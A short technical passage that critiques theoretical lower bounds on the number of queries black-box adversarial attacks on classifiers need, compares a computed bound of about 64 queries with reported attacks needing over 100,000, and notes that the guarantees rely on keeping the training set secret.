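One paper argues that, for a simple network with squared activations and data on two concentric spheres, the number of queries an attack needs grows at least in proportion to the number of input dimensions. It proves this only for a simplified pattern of errors and conjectures that it also holds for the real network.

Another of their theorems links the guarantee to accuracy. If a classifier makes errors on a fraction δ of ordinary inputs, and an ideal attacker could raise this to η, the attacker needs at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)) queries. The constant C accounts for errors being more likely at perturbed points. With δ at 10⁻²⁰, η at one half and C at 1, the bound is about 64 queries, and a larger C lowers it. Carlini and colleagues report that real black-box attacks on image classifiers often need more than 100,000 queries,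 so the theorem guarantees only a tiny fraction of what attackers often need in practice.

These guarantees also depend on keeping the training set secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret in a defence only if the developer can easily replace it after a leak and attackers can't extract it through queries. Replacing a training set means collecting new data and retraining the model. Limiting queries also doesn't protect a model whose weights are public.
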